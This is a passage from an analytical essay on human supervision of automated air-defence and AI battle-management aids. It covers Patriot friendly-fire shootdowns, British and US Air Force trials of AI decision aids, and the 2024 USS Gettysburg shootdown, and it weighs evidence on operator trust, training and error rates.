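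### Why monitoring is hard

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, where the Army trains its air-defence crews, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make crews vigilant at the right moment, and Hawley took on the problem.

His explanation starts with the task automation leaves to the operator, which is watching the system. This is tiring when the system works nearly all the time, and attention fades when nothing happens. After long periods without errors, the operator also comes to believe that checking is unnecessary. When an alarm comes, the operator has to work out what is flying where before he can judge it, and most of his minute may be gone by then. He is also out of practice, because the software normally does the work. Simulators help, but the rare and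 extreme situations in which his judgement matters most are hard to rehearse.

Hawley adds that the Army made these problems worse after the 1991 Gulf War. Confident in Patriot's performance, it used less experienced crews and trained them less. Soldiers practised set procedures, so they, like the software, handled unexpected situations poorly.

He argues that a badly trained crew makes a system in effect fully automatic. If an operator approves every recommendation, semi-automatic mode produces as many wrongful shots as automatic mode, only a little later. The dispute over the Tornado battery's mode may therefore matter less than it seems, because a crew taught to trust the system's label and fire early would probably have fired in either mode.

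Without a definition of adequate training, anyone can call a crew inadequately trained after it misses an error, and the claim cannot be refuted. Hawley partly concedes this weakness, writing that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people supervising such a system. The RAF board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, although it criticised what they had been taught. A fair test would show known false tracks to crews with different training and count how many each group rejected.

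Hawley says he warned of these problems in a 1992 paper. A specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. It was not published until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check what it contained before the war. Hawley claims only that his field can predict what kinds of error will occur, not when or how often.

The F/A-18 shootdown supports only part of Hawley's argument. By Hawley's account, the tactical director lacked a working knowledge of how standby and automatic mode interacted. That fits Hawley's claim that operators of highly automated systems need more expertise than operators of simpler ones, because they have to know what the software will do in response to each of their actions. Boredom does not explain the shootdown well, since everyone knew about the Tornado shootdown and the director was paying attention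 and giving orders.

The standby order also shows how a safeguard can fail. Commanders wanted a person to decide deliberately before each launch, but they placed that decision at a step that sounded like preparation. Taking the batteries out of automatic mode would have been better, because a launcher could then have been ready without firing. They presumably didn't do this because it would have slowed the response to a real ballistic missile.

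### Similar systems in two services

In a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's trust in Patriot with the Navy's caution towards Aegis to separate the effect of the organisation from that of the machine.

The Army made automatic engagement the default because, as its 2002 guidance explained, the operator has very little time to decide once Patriot has classified a target as a ballistic missile. This reasoning assumes that the classification is correct, and Patriot's reputation from 1991 gave crews little reason to question its classifications. Kahn and colleagues argue that doctrine, training and past success together biased operators so strongly that some confirmed false targets even when the mode required their approval.

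Certification could have caught this. But Hawley writes that before the war, Patriot training focused on getting crews certified and measured success by whether they carried out set drills correctly. A crew can pass such a test without having to reject a target. The Navy has several sailors identify a track, so one person's mistake has to get past the others. Its 1991 manual also told watchstanders that their training was never finished, though this is evidence of what the Navy wanted from its sailors, not of how well they performed.

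The comparison is persuasive about the services' written doctrines but weaker about results. Patriot crews in Iraq were defending troops against ballistic missiles, for which automatic fire makes more sense than it does against an unidentified aircraft over a busy strait. Kahn and colleagues compare two Patriot shootdowns, which killed three people, with one by USS Vincennes, which killed 290. These three events can't be used to rank the two doctrines without knowing how many friendly and civilian aircraft each service's crews watched without firing.

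Hawley's models are the Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, standard examples of "high-reliability organisations", which do dangerous work for years with few accidents. Their members expect things to go wrong and look for early signs. Hawley judges that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still didn't in 2017. He also warns that high-reliability units often need a culture that conflicts with that of the rest of their service. The Army, for example, routinely moves Patriot operators to other jobs before they become fully proficient, and a battery commander can't change that alone.

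### Problems known before the war

Ding thinks explanations that blame training start too late in Patriot's history. He traces the system's faults to a software modernisation contract that Raytheon, the main contractor, won in 1985. Raytheon followed the waterfall model, as RCA had with Aegis, so users again tested the system late. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

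This distance between developers and users had caused problems with Patriot before. In 1991 a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

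Ding's best evidence about 2003 is that the problems were already known. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the software or added the problem to the crews' training. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and its members remained "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

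This evidence suggests that the trainers were as much at fault as the developers. Narrower criteria would have kept the false label off the screen, and a lesson on the known error would have given the crew a reason to doubt the label. Narrower criteria are the stronger safeguard because they don't depend on the crew's alertness, but the lesson would have been quicker to provide, since an instructor can warn a crew in an afternoon.

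Ding doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because the IFF failures left them little time or information to overrule the software. This goes too far for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew could have held fire without identifying the aircraft. As the RAF board pointed out, they only had to wait while its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile, so the choice depended on how likely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was, which the crew could have learned from better training.

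The F/A-18 case fits Ding's theory less well, as he acknowledges. It looks more like a "normal accident", a failure that arises when parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresaw. Developers might not have discovered the ghost tracks by testing one radar at a time, although a test with several batteries side by side might have revealed them.

Hawley and Ding disagree less than this suggests. Much of Ding's evidence about Patriot's development comes from Hawley, who also criticises the military for testing systems too late to change them. Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory began the Patriot Vigilance Project by examining how alert the operators were. After reviewing 20 years of the system's history, they warned against blaming the operators too much.

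### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by immediately barring them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Patriot launched no more missiles in that war. Hawley notes that this worked because no more ballistic missiles came. A ballistic missile can hit before a battery gets approval to fire.

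The RAF's commander recommended checking IFF by radio challenge and reply after every take-off, and rewiring the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. Both measures address the Tornado's fault directly, because its crew could have followed the procedures for a broken IFF if they had known theirs had failed.

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, improving the links between air-defence systems, and giving operators more oversight and control. It found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Army has since chosen a common command system that will connect Patriot to its other missile defences, as Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* describes. The Board also expected future wars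 to bring aircraft and missiles at the same time, when operators would need more control but have less time to use it.

By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considers the most important change. The Army had also added oversight to engagement decisions, included situations like those of 2003 in training, and taught soldiers to question the system's classifications. But it had not made training much longer. In tests of new software, crews still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

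The Army also changed its rules on modes. Its later manual, which Brookings quotes, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. The division is reasonable because these missiles leave less time to respond and seldom resemble airliners. However, the rule that applies depends on how the software classifies the target. In 2003 it classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the ghost near White's jet as a ballistic missile. The manual would still let a battery fire automatically in both cases.

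## Trials of AI aids by the Royal Navy and the US Air Force

The Royal Navy and the US Air Force have let military operators try newer AI aids. The Royal Navy tested two at sea in 2021 against real missile targets, but published no measurements. The Air Force has tested aids in simulated battles in Las Vegas since 2025 and has announced large gains in speed, but nearly all of its figures come from the experiments' organisers.

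### Startle and Sycoiea at sea

In May 2021 ten countries took part in Formidable Shield, a three-week air and missile defence exercise off the Hebrides. The destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster used the exercise to try two AI aids against supersonic missile targets. An officer on the Lancaster says in the Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) that earlier experiments with AI had never involved live missiles.

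Startle, made by the British company Roke, monitors the air picture and alerts the operator to possible threats. Sycoiea, made by CGI, combines threat evaluation with weapon assignment, and can do so for one ship or a whole force, according to Scott, in *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of ‘ASD/FS-21'*. Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, led the work to see how well the aids performed outside the laboratory and to collect live data for improving them.

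Most of what the Navy and the government published was praise. A leading seaman on the Lancaster said he had identified missiles more quickly than usual and could "even outwit the operations room". The Navy wrote that Sycoiea helped crews identify missiles and choose weapons faster than the most experienced operator could. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* also credits the aids with earlier detection. Neither account gives a time, the number of missiles, the number of false alerts or a comparison with an unaided crew. Without the number of false alerts, it is hard to know how much an early alert is worth, because a program that raised the alarm for every fast track would also be early.

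The targets were real, but fast, low-flying missiles are among the easier contacts to identify, and a crew on a missile range expects them. The trial was therefore a better test of speed than of judgement. Neither account mentions a contact whose identity was in doubt, such as an airliner off its route.

In January 2025 the UK announced RECODE, an upgrade to the Royal Navy's combat management systems. ASDNews' *Threat Detection Systems on Royal Navy Warships Upgraded* (2025) lists threat evaluation and weapon assignment among the tools these systems provide. Sycoiea is designed for the same tasks, but the upgrade is not evidence that the Navy has adopted it.

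### Intelligent Ship

Dstl also studied what happens when a warship carries several AI aids that give conflicting advice. For example, one program might recommend turning to give a weapon a clear line to an incoming missile, while another recommends holding course to avoid a tanker. The crew, or another program, would then have to choose within seconds.

*Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* (Tate and Cooke, Dstl, 2024) reviews the three-phase Intelligent Ship project. Companies built programs called agents, and the project linked them in a shared test system. One agent planned the ship's route, another managed power and propulsion, and a third predicted what would still work after the ship was damaged. An arbitration agent trained by reinforcement learning settled conflicts between the others' proposals. In the third phase, the team also considered fixed rules, optimisation and probabilistic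 methods for arbitration. The choice depended on how complex the decision was, how fast it had to be and how fully the software had to explain it.

In the second phase, Dstl's military advisers acted as operators in a simulated naval scenario. The researchers assessed their trust, their awareness of the situation and how usable they found the system. These assessments were qualitative, so the paper gives no figure for time saved or mistakes avoided. When an agent offered no course of action, the operators could not tell whether it had failed to find one or was still calculating, and this affected both their trust and their awareness. A line of text on the screen could tell them which, so that a crew with half a minute to act would not spend it waiting for an agent that had already failed.

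For the third phase, the team designed an air-defence crew around the tasks it had to perform instead of the Royal Navy's existing roles and ranks. Tate and Cooke suggest that operators may need to take manual control in peacetime to keep up their skills and learn the software's limits. This would address part of Hawley's complaint about Patriot operators. They also accept that rules or human intervention may remain good enough for many tasks, and cost less.

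Tate and Cooke acknowledge that the experiments used no realistic data, so the project could not show how bad data would affect the agents or their operators. This matters particularly for arbitration, because an arbitrator acts only when agents disagree. If every agent receives the same false track, they may all recommend the same wrong response, and the arbitrator will not intervene.

### How the Air Force ran its experiments

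The Air Force calls its experiments DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each two-week round, programmers write an aid while air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from control centres and radar aircraft, test it and tell them what is wrong with it. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and each of the three 2025 rounds addressed one of them. A larger experiment in 2026, MASH, combined the three.

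| Round | Decision | Speed | Options | Judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | What actions are possible against a contact | 7 times faster | 3 times as many valid ones | Errors "on par" with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon suits a target | Under 10 s, against about 16 min | 30 times as many | About 70% for one tool |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | A full plan, including supporting aircraft | Under 1 min, against about 19 min | Not published | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
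| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | 5 or 6 tasks in the time of one | Not published | Not published |

Most of these figures come from Air Force press releases. The 16-minute figure comes from a general's remarks to reporters, and the MASH figure is one captain's estimate.

American and Canadian battle managers took part in DASH 1, and British operators joined them in DASH 3. Four companies supplied software in the first round and six in each of the others, alongside a team of military programmers each time. The releases give the number of software teams but not the number of operators, so readers cannot tell how many people each result is based on.

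In DASH 1, the battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new aids, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), a release by the public affairs office of the wing involved. The operators therefore always had more practice by the time they used the new aids. The TADMUS researchers varied the order to avoid this. Practice is unlikely to account for all of a sevenfold gain, but it may account for some of it. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the same design, and its figures also come from the Air Force.

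DASH 2 has the best outside reporting, because a DefenseScoop journalist watched part of it. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, explained that a single target might require weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them. A colleague said that matching weapons to a task took about ten minutes by hand. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the aids.

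### Six thousand solutions in an hour

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the machines in DASH 2 made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour.

That is about 300 solutions per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. No battle manager could read them all, so the tools ranked them according to the commander's intent, and an operator would look at the top few. If 70% of a tool's solutions are valid, 90 out of 300 are faulty. Faulty solutions do little harm at the bottom of the list, but a few at the top could get people killed. The Air Force has published overall rates of valid solutions for some tools, but not how often the first recommendation was right.

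The speed figures are inconsistent. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. By that account, the software was 120 times faster at producing a set of options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that it was 400 times faster per option. At Ohlund's figure of 16 times faster, the software would have needed a minute. That figure may be an average over several tools or include some work by the operators, but the Air Force did not explain in the releases how it calculated it.

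### The disagreement over workable options

Ohlund and Claude also gave different impressions of how good the options were. Ohlund said that the software's error rates were "commensurate with human error", which he found notable after only two weeks of programming. One company could have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90% by correcting one algorithm. He said in the official release that having so many options would let commanders carry out several kill chains at once.

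Claude told reporters in September 2025 that the machine-generated options "weren't necessarily completely viable". He expected that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, his example is a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, when it may be unable to detect its target.

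These statements are compatible because Ohlund compared the software with people, while Claude compared it with a workable plan. If people also made many mistakes, the software could match them and still produce a lot of bad plans. The two men also agreed about the cause. Claude said that two weeks left no time to build in "checks and balances", and he expected later versions to improve. They disagreed mainly about what the results allow commanders to do. Ohlund's several kill chains require several sound options, and if 30% of the options are faulty, someone has to find the sound ones first.

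Battle managers and tools with equal error rates can also make different kinds of error. A battle manager who forgets the cloud makes one bad plan, which a colleague may notice, but a tool that ignores cloud will make the same mistake every time an infrared weapon is available. If 30% of a tool's options were faulty at random, the chance that the top three were all faulty would be only 2.7% (0.3³). If all three rely on infrared weapons under a cloudy sky, however, they will all fail, and an operator will not detect the problem by comparing them with one another.

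### The cost of checking

The software's speed matters less if people then have to spend a long time checking its work. The next table uses Claude's figure of ten options in eight seconds and assumes that the operator checks each option before choosing. The battle managers' 16 minutes presumably includes checking, because people can check a plan as they build it.

| Time to check one option | Total if the operator checks three | Total if the operator checks all ten |
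|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 38 s | 1 min 48 s |
| 1 minute | 3 min 8 s | 10 min 8 s |
| 95 seconds | 4 min 53 s | 15 min 58 s |

Checking all ten options at 95 seconds each would use up all the time saved. Ninety-five seconds is a plausible time for finding the subtle errors Claude described. To notice that a plan needs clear skies, the operator has to read the plan, know how the weapon finds its target and look up the weather there. Checking only the top three would still be more than three times faster than planning by hand, but the operator would then be relying on the tool's ranking, and the thousands of other solutions would be useful only for making the top three better.

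Some tools gave reasons for their rankings, which could make the rankings quicker to check. Battle managers told DefenseScoop that the reasons gave them more confidence. That confidence is useful only when the recommendation is right, and Mohan said that the tools sometimes produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. Mohan also said that the Air Force could organise its data better.

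In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, proposed keeping the tasks narrow so that operators can still judge roughly what the results should look like. But some of the most useful suggestions lie outside an operator's experience. The DASH 2 scenario included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers and satellites. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that the aids were valuable because they suggested things he would not have thought of, but that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. Suggestions involving those systems would have been the hardest for him to check.

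### Ninety-seven per cent

Ohlund reported much better results from DASH 3. According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool's plans were 97% viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% for people's plans. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Operators had an hour to solve them and were deliberately put under pressure.

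In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund himself gave several reasons for caution. Most of the operators had trained only for air operations, but the organisers took them "outside of their comfort zone" with problems that combined air, sea, space and cyber operations. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because the real data are classified, everyone worked with unclassified substitutes.

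The operators and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. Under pressure, the operators often forgot or misremembered it. The company with the winning tool had adjusted every spreadsheet beforehand and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Part of the 49-point gap may therefore reflect memory and preparation more than planning skill. A searchable briefing might have helped the operators, and an extra run with one would have shown how much of the gap it closed.

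The Air Force also compared its best tool with people's typical performance. If seven tools each produced valid plans 80% of the time and the judges marked 30 plans from each, luck would probably bring the best score close to 90%. That much luck would not explain the gap between the best tool and the operators' 48%, but it could have raised the tool's score above what it would get in a second test. The Air Force did not publish the scores of the other tools or of the best human team.

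A plan's score also depends on what counts as an error. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and neither account explains how it decided that a plan was viable or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations, the wrong or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce. A plan to use an infrared weapon in cloud is flawed but contains no made-up facts, so judges looking for those could pass it.

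Weather was largely missing from DASH 3 because the simulation could not fully include it. Staff instead announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay themselves. The tools therefore had less opportunity to make the mistake that Claude had described after DASH 2. The 97% is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can apply a fixed set of data consistently, but it does not show that the developers had solved the weather problem.

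Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that units can carry out. If each step took equally long, eliminating this one would save less than 8% of the time. An operator in DASH 3 described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Someone still has to finish them, and the 19-minute comparison does not show how long that takes.

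### Linking the tools together

MASH, held in May 2026, tested chains of three tools. The first tool recommended possible actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons for carrying them out, and the third added the supporting forces. Different companies supplied the tools in each chain, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes how Space Force officers worked beside the battle managers.

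Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each of the three tools is right 90% of the time and any mistake spoils the plan, 73% of plans will be sound. At 70% per tool, the share falls to 34%. A battle manager who checks each tool's output before the next one starts could stop some of these errors, but would lose some of the time the tools save.

The Air Force has published no error rates for MASH. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. By then the team had also had a week of practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis of the data was still under way and that early trends resembled the previous results.

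Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. The research laboratory again compared unaided runs with runs that used companies' tools, and its software showed operators and developers the measurements as they worked. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the scenarios included mid-action changes to the rules of engagement. Ohlund wanted ambiguous problems without a perfect answer, which are closer to the decisions that went wrong on the Vincennes. The release gives no figures for speed or validity.

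### No planted errors

None of the published British or American accounts describes a run in which the organisers deliberately gave operators wrong advice. The software made its own mistakes, so operators probably saw some bad recommendations. But the reports do not include how many bad recommendations operators accepted or how many good ones they rejected. Without those counts, nobody can calculate how accurate the operators and the software were together.

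US Air Force staff already write the scenarios for these trials, so they could easily measure how often battle managers approve faulty plans. They could insert ten faulty plans among a hundred and record which ones the battle managers approve. Researchers have run controlled studies of this kind elsewhere, but seldom with the people who would use these aids in combat.

MASH may have made operators look more careful than they would be in service. The organisers asked them to act as expert evaluators and search for limitations in the software's reasoning, with the developers sitting behind them. A battle manager who has spent months watching the same tool work well, like the Patriot crews of 2003, will probably examine it less closely. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen said that her trust in the tools grew during DASH 3, even though their answers were imperfect. This was reasonable if she kept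 correcting them, but the Air Force reported her increased trust without any measure of whether it was justified.

### The request of September 2026

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI to identify space and missile threats. The project, called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence into one continuously updated account of the threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). According to the request, existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart and to keep their models of enemy threats up to date.

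This task differs from the one in most of the Air Force's trials. In DASH 2, the operators started with an identified target and chose a weapon for it. The new software would have to identify the object, which is harder to check. It would also have the same base-rate problem as Patriot in 2003, because real attacks would be very rare among the harmless objects it tracked. The Pentagon could test for this by mixing a few simulated attacks with a realistic number of satellites, debris and friendly launches, and counting how many of the alarms were correct.

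## USS Gettysburg in 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew had ejected, and the second narrowly missed another. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. The cruiser's crew thought they were shooting at anti-ship cruise missiles from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

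The Navy released a heavily redacted, 152-page report of its investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times gives the fullest timeline of the night, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the report at length. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time, which the military calls Zulu. Red Sea local time was three hours ahead, so the Navy dates the shootdown to 22 December.

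### From the first strike to the cease-fire

The Truman's aircraft took off at about 5 p.m. for the strike group's first attack on the Houthis. The Gettysburg was the group's air-defence command, but it had no part in planning the strikes. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), members of the Gettysburg's CIC team did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. The air wing's air-defence brief did not reach every unit, and the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it.

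The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the strike group spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and attack drones. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to intercept them. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that this had surprised him, and he called his superiors that night with concerns. The change put more friendly jets in the same airspace as the drones and missiles, and probably made it harder to know when each jet was due back.

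At 11:25 the Gettysburg fired its first missile, at a Super Hornet fitted out as a tanker that was approaching the carrier to land. Its pilot and weapon systems officer watched the launch and assumed the cruiser was aiming at a drone they had been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second jet, which had recently refuelled from the first. The pilot lit the afterburners. The missile's motor burned out before it caught up, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet.

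Also at 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed blue tracks, the colour for friendly forces, where an enemy missile had supposedly been. Someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word spread that this might be friendly fire, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off an engagement. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so only an immediate order could have helped the first two jets, but the delay left the third in danger for longer.

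### How a returning jet became a missile

The two systems that should have identified the jets as friendly, IFF and Link 16, were unreliable on the Gettysburg. Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shots, so the outage alone cannot explain the missing identities. But investigators found that the link had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, and they listed a problem with its position and identity reports among the ship's deficiencies.

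The IFF system failed intermittently. Watchstanders described stale displays, which show where an aircraft was when it last replied. They also described missing replies in Mode 5, the encrypted mode that succeeded Mode 4, which make a friendly aircraft appear silent even when it answers correctly. IFF data also failed to match up with the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one track. If a reply does not attach to the combined track, the computer may keep treating that track as unidentified although the aircraft has answered.

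The radar picture also had gaps. The ship reduced the coverage of its main radar, the SPY-1, while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An E-2D Hawkeye, a carrier-based radar aircraft, was overhead but had trouble with its own radar. Judging from the timing, when the SPY-1 returned to full coverage, the jets may have appeared as new tracks close to the ships, with no history to show that they had taken off from the carrier. A low-flying missile would also appear suddenly at close range.

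A jet coming in to land descends towards the carrier, as an anti-ship missile does, but it should be flying much more slowly. According to The Washington Times (2025), "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly, and speed may have been one of them. But observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the CIC team took them for missiles.

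### How much a missing reply proves

A missing IFF reply is good evidence of an enemy only if a friend would have answered. Suppose a contact is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet before it is challenged. A missile never replies, and a working IFF system shows replies from 98% of friends. The chance that a silent contact is a missile is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02), or 98%. If the IFF system has failed, it shows no replies from friends either, so the chance stays at 50%.

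The last column of the table is for a crew who think nearly every friendly aircraft has landed, so they are 99% sure the contact is a missile before they challenge it.

| State of the IFF system | Friends that appear silent | Chance of a missile, starting from 50% | Chance of a missile, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2% | 98% | 99.98% |
| Down half the time | 51% | 66% | 99.5% |
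| Dead | 100% | 50% | 99% |

In the earlier example of weapon assignment, the threshold for firing was five-sixths. A crew starting from 50% would fall below that threshold once they thought there was more than about an 18% chance that IFF was down, but a crew who believed that everyone had landed would stay far above it even if they knew IFF was down.

The Gettysburg's crew were wrong about both the landings and the IFF. With these numbers, they would still have been 98% sure of a missile if they had corrected only their belief about the landings, and 99% sure if they had corrected only the one about IFF. Correcting both would have brought them down to 50%.

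The two mistakes may also have had a common cause. If the observers concluded that the jets had landed partly because they saw no friendly symbols on their screens, the faulty systems both helped create that belief and seemed to confirm it. A missing IFF reply gave similar false confirmation to the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado. Radio communication may also have contributed to the mistake on the Gettysburg, because some messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned.

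### Trust in a data feed

Investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). This differs from trusting a recommendation too much, because a recommendation appears at a particular moment, when an operator can question it. IFF and Link 16 run continuously in the background, and a failure in either may show the operator nothing new. The operator sees a track without an identity and attributes this to the aircraft when the fault is in the equipment.

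The two kinds of trust also depend on different knowledge. A crew need to know how often the aid's recommendations are right in situations like theirs, and whether a data feed is working now. Several watchstanders on the Gettysburg told investigators that IFF had failed often, so its general unreliability was known. But the CIC had changed shifts while the jets were returning, and the new watch did not know that IFF was malfunctioning.

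The investigation attributes the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Intermittent faults may encourage that expectation, even on a ship with so many. If a system usually recovers by itself, people get used to working without it for a while, and a watchstander who has heard nothing will assume it has recovered. The crew also failed to report the problems properly up the chain of command, and the strike group left the IFF failures largely unaddressed.

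### The captain and his team

Investigators blamed Hodges most. They found that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses in his equipment and his watch team. The Navy had already relieved him of command in January 2025. A senior official said the Navy had acted against all the operators involved, with measures ranging from the loss of a watch qualification to procedures under military law, but would not publish the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*.

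Whether the finding against Hodges is fair depends on what counts as available information. The same investigators wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his CIC team could not help him regain it. Some of the information that should have stopped him was therefore probably on the ship, but he had not taken it in. Similarly, Aegis held the airliner's true altitude while the Vincennes's captain heard that it was descending. The finding is fair in that a captain is responsible for how his ship gathers and passes on information, but it is harder to defend as a judgement of what one officer should have worked out in the time he had.

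His team could have corrected him. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. This is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague, even a senior one, is making a mistake. Breaking Defense reports that people up and down the chain of command missed warning signs or did not voice concerns. Forceful backup can work even when the data are bad. A watchstander who knew that two jets were on their final approach, and said so, could have stopped the first shot without knowing whether the IFF system was working.

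The Gettysburg's crew had little practice working with the strike group they were defending. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the ship operated with the group on only seven. It reached the Red Sea on 18 December, three days before the strikes. A shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast had earlier cut the group's joint training at sea from ten days to two. One strike group official told investigators that the group never had the chance to find out what did not work and try something else. On the night of the shootdown, the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information.

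Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk from the state of the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. Although a captain can require watchstanders to report an IFF fault at every change of shift, he cannot give his ship more time with the carrier.

### Repairs to Aegis

The Navy's summary understates the equipment problems. It lists training, backup and cohesion as causes but does not mention equipment. In a passage that TWZ quotes, however, investigators include the deficient condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances they considered when judging the decision to fire. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although it also describes malfunctions in the ship's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar.

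Navy officials also told reporters about a wider software problem. One said that more than 30 surface warships had taken part in sustained combat, and that the Navy had identified several faults in the Aegis code that put crews at risk. The problem with how IFF worked with other systems affected ships "across the board", not just cruisers.

The faults on the Gettysburg had been recurring for weeks before the shootdown. Since then, the Navy has spent over $55 million on correcting deficiencies in Aegis across the fleet. That is close to the $60 million at which it valued another F/A-18F, which the Truman lost in May 2025 when an arresting wire failed. The officials did not say how much of the money went on IFF, and the work was still under way when they spoke. The Navy has also started 15 training initiatives.

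These repairs should make the IFF system fail less often. When it does fail, a watchstander will still need some way of finding out.

### What an AI aid might have changed

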